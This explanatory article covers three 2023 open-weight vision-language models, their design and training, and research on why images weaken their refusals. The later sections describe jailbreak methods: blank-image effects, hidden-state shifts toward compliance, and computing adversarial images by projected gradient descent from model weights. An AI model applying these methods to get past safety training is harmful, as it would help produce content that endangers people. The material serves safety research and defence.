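# MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, LLaVA and later open-weight vision-language models: their safety and the publication of attacks on them

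## The three models and how they were built

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. OpenAI presented one, GPT-4, in March 2023, but kept its design secret and did not let anyone download it. Over the next two months, research groups released three models that could hold a similar conversation about a picture. MiniGPT-4 came from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. LLaVA, short for Large Language and Vision Assistant, came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University. InstructBLIP came from Salesforce Research, working with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. All three are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters, whatever licence covers the code and data.

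Each of the three models contains a chat model that refuses some harmful requests because its developers trained it to, a process called safety training. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) attacked all three models in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, an early demonstration that a picture can be a jailbreak. Researchers have used the three models as test subjects ever since.

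### From a photograph to an answer

In all three models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those into vectors that a language model can take as input, and the language model generates the answer. Good image encoders and language models already existed in early 2023. The teams mainly had to connect them, so small groups could build the models with a few days of computing or less.

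A user might give MiniGPT-4 a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a yellow taxi in city traffic and ask, "What is unusual about this image?" The software first scales the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. The image encoder then cuts it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each patch that reflects its content and its surroundings.

The connector then uses a small network called a Q-Former to reduce the patches to 32 vectors. The Q-Former has 32 learned "queries", each of which collects information from all the patches and returns one vector. After that, a single linear layer multiplies each vector by a matrix to give it the same length as the vectors that the language model uses for words.

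The language model, Vicuna, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. In the template given in *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the sequence consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the 32 image vectors between two tags, the tokens of the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Vicuna processes the image vectors the same way as token vectors. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer ends.

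In the *InstructBLIP* paper, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) gave this photograph and question to MiniGPT-4's public demo. The answer described a man standing on the back of a yellow taxi with a blue backpack, but missed the ironing. InstructBLIP identified both the ironing and the taxi. LLaVA's published answer mentioned the ironing but placed the man on a minivan.

Zhu and colleagues treat the connector's output as a "soft prompt", because the 32 vectors do not have to match any word in Vicuna's vocabulary. This matters for security because the vectors can take any value that some arrangement of pixels produces. The steps from pixel to answer are also differentiable, so anyone with the weights can calculate how a small change to one pixel would shift the probability of a given answer.

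### MiniGPT-4: one trained layer

The KAUST team suspected that GPT-4's skill with images came from a more advanced language model. To test this, they changed as little as possible. They took their encoder (the vision transformer ViT-G/14) and Q-Former from BLIP-2, an earlier Salesforce model. Their language model was Vicuna, a chat model that its developers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT. The team froze all of these parts, so their parameters stayed the same during training, and trained only the linear layer.

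Training had two stages. In the first, the team trained the layer on about 5 million images with short captions from the Conceptual Captions, SBU and LAION collections. This took 20,000 steps and about ten hours on four A100 graphics processors. Afterwards the model could identify what was in a picture but often repeated itself or broke off mid-sentence.

For the second stage, the team had the model describe 5,000 images at length, used ChatGPT to correct the text, and then checked the results by hand, keeping about 3,500 descriptions. Fine-tuning on them took seven minutes on one A100. On 100 test images, the failure rate fell from 35% to 2% for descriptions and from 32% to 1% for poems.

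Training more of the connector did not help. With three linear layers instead of one, accuracy on A-OKVQA, a test of questions about images, fell from 58.2% to 49.7%. Fine-tuning the Q-Former as well brought it to 52.1%. Removing the Q-Former lowered accuracy only slightly, to 56.9%. A variant that also adapted Vicuna and trained on more question-answering data reached 67.2%, but the main model keeps Vicuna unchanged. Its trained part is so small that the project's own download was 45MB, according to a note by the programmer Simon Willison, also titled *MiniGPT-4*. Users had to add the much larger Vicuna and LLaMA weights.

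Both stages of MiniGPT-4's training use image descriptions. Neither includes examples meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, with or without a picture, so any refusals it makes come from Vicuna.

### InstructBLIP: a connector that reads the question

Salesforce also started from BLIP-2 but trained a different part of it, the Q-Former. According to *BLIP-2* (2023), the original model was trained on 129 million images with the encoder and language model frozen. Dai and colleagues kept both frozen and trained the Q-Former further so that the model would follow instructions as well as write captions. The Q-Former contains most of the 188 million parameters they count as trainable. They made four versions with the same ViT-g/14 encoder, two using Google's FlanT5 as the language model and two using Vicuna at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Attack researchers mostly use the Vicuna versions.

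In BLIP-2, the Q-Former extracts the same 32 vectors from an image whatever the user asks. InstructBLIP feeds the question to the Q-Former as well as to the language model, so the vectors depend on the question. In the ironing example, the word "unusual" can affect which parts of the picture reach Vicuna. Removing this feature from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna version lowered its accuracy on iVQA, a video question-answering test, from 52.2% to 36.8%.

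The data were far broader than MiniGPT-4's. The team collected 26 public datasets covering 11 kinds of task, wrote 10 to 15 instruction templates for each task, trained on 13 of the datasets and kept the other 13 for testing. One of the training sets was the instruction data that the LLaVA team had just released. Sizes ran from 9,000 questions to 14 million captioned web images, so sampling in proportion to size would have drowned the small sets. The team instead drew from dataset $d$, with $S_d$ examples, with probability

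$$p_d = \frac{\sqrt{S_d}}{\sum_i \sqrt{S_i}}$$

and then adjusted some weights by hand. Under the formula alone, a set about 1,560 times larger than another supplies only about 39 times as many examples. Training finished within a day and a half on 16 A100s.

Of the 26 datasets, HatefulMemes comes closest to safety content. It is a collection of memes that a model must classify as hateful or not. The team used it only as a test, and it measures whether the model recognises hateful content, not whether it declines to write it.

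MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP leave the language model unchanged. Qi and colleagues point out that, without an image, the Vicuna-based versions are therefore identical to plain Vicuna. Any difference from Vicuna in how they respond to a harmful request must come from the image vectors, and a researcher can measure it by running the same request with and without a picture.

### LLaVA: fine-tuning the language model too

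Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a simpler connector and a more thorough training recipe. LLaVA has no Q-Former. Its encoder $g$ is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. For an image $X_v$ the encoder returns a grid of patch features $Z_v$, and one trained matrix $W$ converts them into vectors $H_v$ of the same length as Vicuna's word vectors:

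$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Training maximises the probability of the correct answer $X_a$, token by token, given the image, the instructions and the tokens so far:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, which differ between the two stages. In the first stage, $\theta$ is only $W$, which the team trained on 595,000 captioned images from CC3M while keeping the encoder and language model frozen. In the second stage, $\theta$ includes $W$ and all of Vicuna's parameters, and only the encoder stays frozen.

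A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 examples used in the second stage, without seeing the images. The team gave it each image's captions and the names and positions of the objects in the image, and asked for conversations about the image (58,000 examples), detailed descriptions (23,000) and questions that need reasoning (77,000). This stage accounts for most of LLaVA's ability as an assistant. On the team's own 90-question test, judged by GPT-4, LLaVA scored 85.1% of what text-only GPT-4 scored when working from written descriptions of the images. Without the second stage, LLaVA scored 21.5% on the same measure.

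The original LLaVA paper states that the second training stage updates the language model, but later accounts sometimes blur this. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the language model as frozen or lightly fine-tuned. By July 2023 the project also supported LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. The standard recipe, though, changes the released Vicuna model itself, so LLaVA's refusals may differ from Vicuna's even when the user sends no image. None of the three kinds of training example is meant to teach refusal.

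| | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-G/14, frozen | ViT-g/14, frozen | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen |
| Connector | Frozen Q-Former and one trained linear layer | Trained Q-Former that also reads the question, then a linear layer | One trained linear layer |
| Language model | Vicuna, frozen | Vicuna or FlanT5, frozen | Vicuna, fine-tuned in stage 2 |
| Caption training | About 5 million pairs | 129 million images (BLIP-2's set) | 595,000 pairs |
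| Later training | About 3,500 descriptions | 13 datasets | 158,000 examples written by GPT-4 |

Two of the names in the table, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, each cover more than one model. A copy of the MiniGPT-4 README on RepoMind records a second version, from 28 August 2023, that uses Meta's Llama 2 in place of Vicuna. The LLaVA that Qi and colleagues attacked also used Llama 2, in the 13-billion-parameter chat version, which had more safety training than Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5, from September 2023, is a separate model with a larger connector. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains that LLaVA-1.5 replaced the linear layer with a multi-layer perceptron, a small network with more than one layer, and added academic question-answering data, which Hugging Face's *LLaVA Model Card* puts at 450,000 examples. Readers need to check which language model a paper used before comparing its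 results for "LLaVA" or "MiniGPT-4" with those of other papers.

### What the teams said about safety, and what shipped with the weights

The MiniGPT-4 paper has no section on misuse and describes no filter. Its analysis of limitations covers hallucination (the model describes things that are not in the picture, such as white tablecloths in a restaurant) and errors about where objects are. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues warned that InstructBLIP inherits faults of its language models, including made-up text and biased output. They advised against using it in any application without first assessing safety and fairness for that application, but did not report such an assessment.

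The LLaVA team gave the most thought to abuse. Their paper lists two precautions against malicious input. OpenAI's content filter screened the text that users typed, and a second filter screened uploaded images for sexual or otherwise harmful content. They also argued that the research benefits of release outweighed the potential harm, partly because other researchers could then study the model and develop better protections.

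Those filters are separate programs that check an input before the model receives it. They could protect the team's hosted demo, where every request passed through the team's server, but they are not part of the downloadable parameters. Liu, Li and colleagues' *LLaVA* README of July 2023 gives instructions for running the model at home, by starting a local server or loading an image from the command line, but neither method includes a step that turns on either filter. According to the README, a compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter model could run on a graphics card with 12GB of memory, which a gaming PC might have. When LLaVA was run this way, the only protection left was the refusals that its language model had learned.

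Each model contains parts that belong to other people, so its licensing is mixed. Ecosyste.ms lists MiniGPT-4's code under the BSD 3-Clause licence, and its *awesome-llama* list gives Apache 2.0 for LLaVA's code. Both licences permit commercial use. The weights came with tighter terms. LLaVA's July 2023 notice restricted the data, code and checkpoint to research, and also required users to respect the terms of LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT-4. The notice in a later version of the GitHub README is less strict, applying only the original licences of the datasets and base models. The hosting company Replicate describes the Vicuna versions of InstructBLIP as licensed for research use only.

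A model card usually documents a model's purpose and risks. According to Hugging Face's *InstructBLIP model* page, the Salesforce team did not write one for InstructBLIP, so staff at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, wrote it. The card now includes a note that the release is for research only and that users should evaluate safety before deploying it. The file history of Salesforce's *instructblip-vicuna-7b* shows edits to the card long after the first upload, so the note was probably added after the 2023 release.

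To comply with LLaMA's licence, Vicuna's developers published only the difference between their weights and Meta's, so for a while users had to get the original LLaMA weights separately and add the two together. In *Prepare Vicuna Weights*, a user named cleblainclb complained of requesting the LLaMA weights and getting no answer. InstructBLIP users no longer have to assemble the weights themselves, because its Hugging Face page offers a complete model that loads with a few lines of code. Licence terms still bind anyone who downloads the model, but they don't prevent it from running.

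### White-box attacks, black-box attacks and the success rate

A white-box attack uses the model's weights, usually to compute gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the answer. Anyone can mount one against an open-weight model. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs, as with a commercial chatbot. The attacker can prepare an image on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, or send many queries and estimate the gradients from the replies.

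Most papers report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MMJ-Bench*, a comparison of attacks and defences, define it for a set $D$ of harmful requests $x_t$ paired with images $x_i$ as

$$\text{ASR}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_i,\, x_t) \in D} I\big(F(x_i, x_t)\big)$$

where $F$ is the model and $I$ equals 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The formula leaves open who decides what counts as success, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Weng and colleagues ran 200 harmful requests through each attack and had two automated judges score the answers, GPT-4 and a classifier from an earlier benchmark called HarmBench. For one attack on LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4 put the success rate at 84% and the classifier put it at 50.5%. A rate without a named judge is therefore hard to interpret,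 and so is a comparison between papers that used different judges.

Qi and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 an ordinary, unaltered image along with requests for help with violence or crime, and judged the answers by hand. Even without an attack, the model produced harmful content 50.1% of the time. If a paper reported an 80% success rate for an attack on such requests, the attack would have raised the rate of harmful answers by only about 30 percentage points.

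### Why researchers still use models from 2023

By late 2026 these models are several generations old. Alibaba's Qwen-VL, which Weng and colleagues tested alongside them, has had several more capable successors, and other developers have released strong open-weight VLMs. The three original models no longer seem to be maintained. As of November 2026, LLaVA's code had last been changed in August 2024.

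People still use these models, though. Hugging Face counted 13,466 downloads of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 in a single month in mid-2026, and 151,722 of the smaller Vicuna-based version of InstructBLIP in a month in early 2025. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one script can download a model many times. Some new work also builds on the design. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), for example, applies the LLaVA approach to radar images.

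Security researchers keep using these models because they are small enough to attack on modest hardware, their weights allow gradient calculations, and years of published results provide a comparison for any new attack or defence. Wide use also encourages further use. Weng and colleagues say they chose their models because security researchers already use them widely. However, a high attack success rate on a 2023 model with little or no safety training on images is weak evidence that the attack would work on a newer model that had more.

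## Where their refusals come from and why an image weakens them

MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA inherit their refusals from the language models inside them. Vicuna learned to refuse because some of the ChatGPT conversations it was fine-tuned on contained refusals. Meta was more deliberate in training LLaMA-2-Chat to refuse. It fine-tuned the model on example answers to instructions, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chat model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Both Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat were trained on text alone, so neither was trained to refuse a request that came with a picture.

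The two models differ even on plain text, where Vicuna's refusals are easy to get around. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave each model 500 harmful instructions and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna answered 3.3% and LLaMA-2-Chat answered none. When the researchers added an instruction to begin the reply with agreement, Vicuna answered 69.4% and LLaMA-2-Chat 7.5%.

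VLMs built on these models show the same pattern. For *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) typed 500 harmful questions into several VLMs without an image, tried each question five times and judged the replies by hand. MiniGPT-4 answered 23.8% of the questions at least once with LLaMA-2-Chat, 50.6% with the smaller Vicuna and 83.4% with the larger one. Training MiniGPT-4 doesn't change the language model, so the choice of language model probably explains these gaps. The VLM also inherits its language model's weaknesses. The LLaMA-2-Chat version answered only 5.1% of questions on seven of the ten topics but 67.3% on the other three, where Gong and colleagues judged LLaMA-2-Chat's own safety training to be poor.

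Adding an image can weaken refusals much further, even if the image is blank. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested 1,110 malicious requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the request did not need. They ran every request in five forms and used another language model, Llama 3.1, to judge whether each reply was safe.

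| Input to LLaVA-1.5 | Unsafe replies, 7B | Unsafe replies, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Request and a written caption of the photograph | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Request and the photograph | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% |
| Request and the photograph with added noise | 57.2% | 32.9% |

The effect was smaller on a set of 330 jailbreak prompts collected mostly from the internet. The 7B model replied unsafely to 12.7% of them without an image and 23.9% with a blank image.

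Researchers have proposed three explanations for weaker refusals in vision-language models. Visual fine-tuning may erode the language model's safety training. Images may produce internal representations that text-only safety training never covered. Or an image may shift the model's internal state away from refusal, even when the model has detected that the request is harmful.

### Erosion by visual fine-tuning

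Erosion can only happen where training updates the language model, as in LLaVA. To measure it, Zong and colleagues gave the same text, again with no image, to each VLM and to the chat model it started from. They used the 500 harmful instructions and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to "shoot" a photo.

| Model | Harmful instructions answered | Unsafe XSTest questions answered | Safe XSTest questions answered |
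|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, retrained on cleaned data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

Unlike MiniGPT-4, MiniGPT-v2 adapts its language model with LoRA. Both fine-tuned VLMs answered more questions of every kind, including safe ones that their language models had wrongly refused. Visual training seems to make a model more willing to answer in general.

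One possible cause was harmful material in the training data. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 247 examples in LLaVA-1.5's training set. Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, which gave the results in the "cleaned data" row. The retrained model was somewhat safer than the original LLaVA-1.5 but still much less safe than Vicuna, so the harmful examples explain only part of the loss of safety.

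Lee, Kim and colleagues found a much larger loss in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024). They trained the 7B LLaMA-2-Chat on LLaVA's data after filtering out unsafe text and images. On two text-only safety tests, the average attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, as judged by a newer Llama-Guard. Most of the rise came from WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised requests. Performance on ordinary language tasks hardly changed. Of the models in these experiments, this one is closest to the larger LLaMA-2-Chat version of LLaVA that Qi and colleagues attacked.

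Lee and colleagues then tried to prevent the erosion by freezing layers 6 to 14 of the language model during visual training, because earlier research had found that these layers matter most for recognising and declining malicious requests. Safety improved on text-only requests, but only modestly on requests with images. Freezing the upper layers instead helped less, even though visual training had changed them more. If erosion were the main reason that images weaken refusals, protecting layers 6 to 14 should have helped about as much with images as without them.

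The blank-image results point the same way. Every row for the 7B model in the first table comes from the same weights. Whatever visual training had done to LLaVA-1.5's refusals, it had already done it when the model gave unsafe replies to just 1.9% of requests without an image. Something else has to explain the jump to 56.9%. (Liu, Shang and colleagues describe the text-only runs as a test of the underlying language model. For LLaVA-1.5 they actually test the fine-tuned version of Vicuna, so their comparison doesn't measure erosion.)

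### Inputs that safety training never covered

A language model keeps a vector, called a hidden state, for each token and updates it at every layer. The hidden state at the last input token matters most for refusal because the model uses it to choose the first word of the reply. Safety training on text teaches the model to refuse when it has the hidden states that harmful text produces, but the model may not refuse if an image produces a hidden state unlike any of those.

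Liu, Shang and colleagues looked for such a difference in LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, a similar model that also uses Vicuna. They took the last token's hidden state from the top layer and reduced it to the two directions along which the inputs varied most. Text-only inputs and inputs with an image formed separate groups, whether the image was the original, blank or noisy. The models therefore represent the two kinds of input differently, as almost any VLM would, but this doesn't establish that the difference causes the unsafe replies.

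They therefore estimated how a blank image changes the hidden state and reversed that change while the model was running. Unsafe replies from the 7B LLaVA-1.5 to the original requests fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported smaller reductions from the same correction on that model. The attack success rate fell from 77.3% to 73.8% on one set of harmful requests with related images, and from 80.6% to 49.2% on another. The change made by a blank image is probably only part of what weakens refusals when the image relates to the request.

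*FigStep* offers more specific evidence, including from a model whose language model was frozen. The attack puts a harmful instruction into a picture as written text and pairs it with a neutral typed prompt. To see why it worked, Gong and colleagues took prohibited questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions for each topic. They put each question in three formats: the plain question, a text-only prompt containing all the words used in the attack, and the attack itself with its picture. They then plotted the last layer's hidden vector for each prompt in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together.

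In MiniGPT-4, the harmless and prohibited questions formed clearly separate groups in both text formats but overlapping groups in the picture format. Gong and colleagues report similar results for LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, another open-weight VLM. They conclude that training had aligned the image vectors with the language model's vectors in meaning but not in safety. The model could read the instruction in the picture, since it answered it, but its internal state did not mark the instruction as prohibited the way it did for typed text.

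This is good evidence for a gap in coverage, but a t-SNE plot can distort distances, and the paper gives no numerical measure of the overlap. The typed part of the prompt was also the same for harmless and prohibited pictures, which by itself would make their final hidden vectors more similar.

Newer models still seem to refuse mainly in response to text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched ten VLMs for individual neurons that cause refusals. It replaced each candidate neuron's activity with its average on safe requests and measured how much the probability of a refusal fell. With harmful text it found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and silencing them reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. With harmful images it found at most nine. A separate analysis needed about five directions in the models'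 internal space to capture text safety, and at least 50 to capture visual safety.

The same study paired pictures with a neutral request for the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates across models ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful scenes and from 61% to 100% for pictures of harmful text. The 2023 models had tended to answer instructions written in pictures, so developers appear to have extended refusals to text in images faster than to harmful scenes.

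### A shift away from refusal

The *FigStep* plots suggest that the model fails to recognise harmful content in an image, but that cannot fully explain why it answers a plainly harmful typed request when the image is blank. Wei and colleagues argue that in such cases the model recognises the harm but does not refuse. They studied the 7B LLaVA-1.5, the 7B ShareGPT4V and InternVL-Chat-19B, using 7,290 inputs with openly harmful text and 3,000 ordinary inputs.

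They sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model had refused or complied. In LLaVA-1.5's hidden states, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the direction of next-greatest variation separated refusals from successful jailbreaks. Simple classifiers could tell all three groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. This suggests that the model had not simply mistaken the harmful requests for harmless ones, since the jailbreaks would then have looked like the harmless inputs.

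The researchers also found that many harmful replies contained safety warnings, which they took as further evidence that the model had recognised the harm. This evidence is weaker because their list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which also appear in replies unrelated to safety.

To measure the image's effect, they ran each request with and without its image. If $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the last token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ for the full input $x$, and $x'$ is the same input without the image, the change caused by the image is

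$$\Delta h^{(\ell)}(x) = h^{(\ell)}(x) - h^{(\ell)}(x')$$

This change also contains ordinary information about the picture. To isolate the part related to jailbreaking, they averaged the hidden states of successful jailbreaks, $\mu_{\text{jail}}$, and of refusals, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and defined a direction $d$ of length 1 from the refusals to the jailbreaks. The jailbreak-related shift $s$ is how far the image moves the hidden state along that direction:

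$$d^{(\ell)} = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)} \rVert}, \qquad s^{(\ell)}(x) = \Delta h^{(\ell)}(x)^{\top} d^{(\ell)}$$

Dividing $s$ by the length of the whole change gives a number between −1 and 1. This number tended to be above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. In LLaVA-1.5, the shift and the attack success rate both grew as the researchers removed noise from a harmful picture, and both were higher for pictures that matched the request more closely.

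Some of this is built into the method, since a direction that runs from refusals to jailbreaks will tend to give jailbreaks higher scores. Changing the hidden state while leaving the request and image alone gives better evidence. Removing the shift from LLaVA-1.5 reduced the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4% on one test set and from 81.4% to 11.7% on another. Removing a change of the same size in a random direction left the rates at 84.2% and 81.7%. Pushing refused requests along the jailbreak direction turned 67.7% to 80.1% of them into jailbreaks, depending on the strength of the push. Pushing them in random directions converted at most 1.6%.

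Ordinary images cause a similar shift. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) compared the average effects of benign and jailbreak images at three layers in each of five models. The two effects pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity (where 1 means identical directions) was at least 0.75 in every case and 0.95 in the middle of the 7B LLaVA-1.5. In that model, jailbreak images pushed the state further than benign ones did. This could explain why a blank image weakens LLaVA-1.5's refusals and a harmful one often weakens them more.

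Yin and colleagues also subtracted the benign-image shift from LLaVA-1.5 on 63 requests that it had refused as text. The model refused 15.9% of them when they came with jailbreak images and 61.9% once the shift was removed. A random change of equal size made no difference. These figures come from searching the start of each reply for refusal phrases, and the size of the effect depends heavily on that method. Across all fifteen combinations of model and layer, removing the shift raised refusals by an average of 41 percentage points by phrase search but only 8 points according to a language model judge, which had counted most of the replies as refusals even before the shift was removed.

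In newer models, an image can also keep the model from recognizing that a request is harmful. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) measures how strongly the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-32B point in a direction associated with refusal. Replacing a harmful object in the picture with something else nearly eliminated that signal in the late layers, even though the instruction still targeted the original object. Refusal here seems to have depended on the model seeing something harmful, which fits a failure to recognize harm better than it fits Wei and colleagues' explanation for openly harmful text.

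### What a blank image shows

Adding a blank image to an otherwise unchanged request tests whether the mere presence of an image affects refusals, regardless of what it shows. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind, using 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. It covered 17 open-weight models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings. The blank image made 7 settings clearly less likely to refuse and 10 clearly more likely, so an image doesn't always weaken refusals.

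Including harmless requests lets the researchers distinguish a model that has become worse at recognising harm from one that has become more willing to answer everything. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ the share of harmless requests refused and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

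Here $d'$ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and $c$ is the refusal threshold. A higher $c$ means fewer refusals overall.

Two of the tested models are versions of the 7B LLaVA-1.5 that Zong and colleagues had trained. They trained one on cleaned data, and for the other they added about 3,000 safety examples with images to the training set.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B version | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, blank image | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, blank image |
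|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data | 61.8% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 4.8% |
| Safety examples with images | 87.2% | 95.4% | 56.8% | 71.9% |

In the cleaned-data version, $d'$ was 1.11 without the image and 1.12 with it, while the threshold $c$ rose by 0.85. With the image, the model separated harmful from harmless requests about as well but refused far fewer of both, as expected if the image shifts it away from refusal. Neutral text added in place of the image moved the threshold by only 0.11, so the longer input is not the main cause.

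In the version trained on safety examples with images, the blank image had the opposite effect. Both versions have the same design and started from the same language model, so the design alone does not make an image weaken refusals. The effect probably reversed because only the version trained on those examples had learned to refuse when an image was present, which supports the coverage explanation. This is an inference from two models, though, and Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain why some models become stricter and others looser.

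Pixtral-12B did get worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused 48.2% of harmful requests without the image and 23.8% with it, while its refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. Across the 22 settings, $d'$ clearly fell in 8, rose in 3 and showed no clear change in 11.

Zhang and colleagues also tested where in the process the image acts by preventing every token after the image from drawing on the image's vectors. Adding the image had cut the cleaned-data LLaVA-1.5's refusals of harmful requests from 61.1% to 29.2%, and the block raised them to 55.0%. In LLaVA-1.5 the image comes before the request, so it could have changed how the model processed the request as well as the final decision. In most of the other models the image came after the request. A language model processes its input from left to right, so the image cannot have affected how those models represented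 the request. The blank image still clearly moved the threshold in 14 of 19 settings with those models, so there it must have acted later, closer to the decision to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues dispute Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text. The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because most of the models Li and colleagues tested refused over 90% of openly harmful requests without an image, which left little room for an image to raise refusals. Both studies included Qwen3-VL-8B, and both found that a blank image raised its refusals of harmful requests from about 97% to 98.5%. Only Zhang and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that sound risky, and a blank image raised its refusals of those from 50.3% to 77.6%. The text probably dominates when a request is blatantly harmful and the model has strong safety training, but neither condition is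 certain to hold with the 2023 models.

### Frozen language models and LLaVA

The coverage and shift explanations fit MiniGPT-4 and the Vicuna versions of InstructBLIP, but the erosion explanation does not, because Vicuna stayed frozen during training. The first two are compatible. Text-only safety training does not settle how a model responds to images, and the shift describes what then happens inside the model when it receives one.

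There is little direct evidence for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. The *FigStep* plots cover MiniGPT-4, but the four studies that tested blank images or measured shifts in LLaVA-1.5 included neither model. InstructBLIP could also behave differently because its connector takes the request as input, so the image vectors may contain some information from the harmful text.

All three explanations apply to LLaVA. Visual fine-tuning weakens its refusals on text, and an image can weaken them further. For plainly worded requests to the 7B LLaVA-1.5, the image matters far more. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful instructions it answered from 3.3% to 6.5%, while adding a blank image raised the share of unsafe replies from 1.9% to 56.9% on a different set of requests. The results with LLaMA-2-Chat suggest that fine-tuning matters more when requests are disguised.

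Separating the two effects properly takes three runs on the same requests: the original chat model on text, LLaVA on text, and LLaVA with a blank image. The gap between the first two runs measures erosion, and the gap between the last two measures the effect of adding an image.

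## Attacks that compute an image from the model's weights

A blank image or an unrelated photograph can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Someone with the model's weights can weaken them much more by computing an adversarial image, one whose pixels are chosen to change a model's behaviour. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a single adversarial image could make MiniGPT-4 comply with many kinds of harmful request. Later attacks on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA often reuse the objective from that study or compare results with it.

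### What the weights make possible

A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 150,528 colour values (red, green and blue for each pixel). An attacker who sees only the model's replies has to guess which values to change to make a chosen sentence more probable. If the attacker has the weights, they can run one backward pass through the model to get the gradients, which show how a small change to each value would affect that probability.

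Qi and colleagues used the gradients in a standard method called projected gradient descent. The software moves every colour value slightly in the direction that helps the attack, returns any value outside the permitted range to it, and recalculates the gradients. They repeated this 5,000 times per image, changing only the image and not the model's weights.

An attacker can compute such an image with only part of a model's weights. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes harmless-looking images that overcame the safety training of several VLMs, and computing them required access only to the vision encoder. Encoders such as CLIP are public, so a developer who builds on one may expose that part of the system even if the language model stays secret.

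### The objective

Qi and colleagues looked for the image that makes a small set of harmful sentences as probable as possible:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid \hat{x})$$

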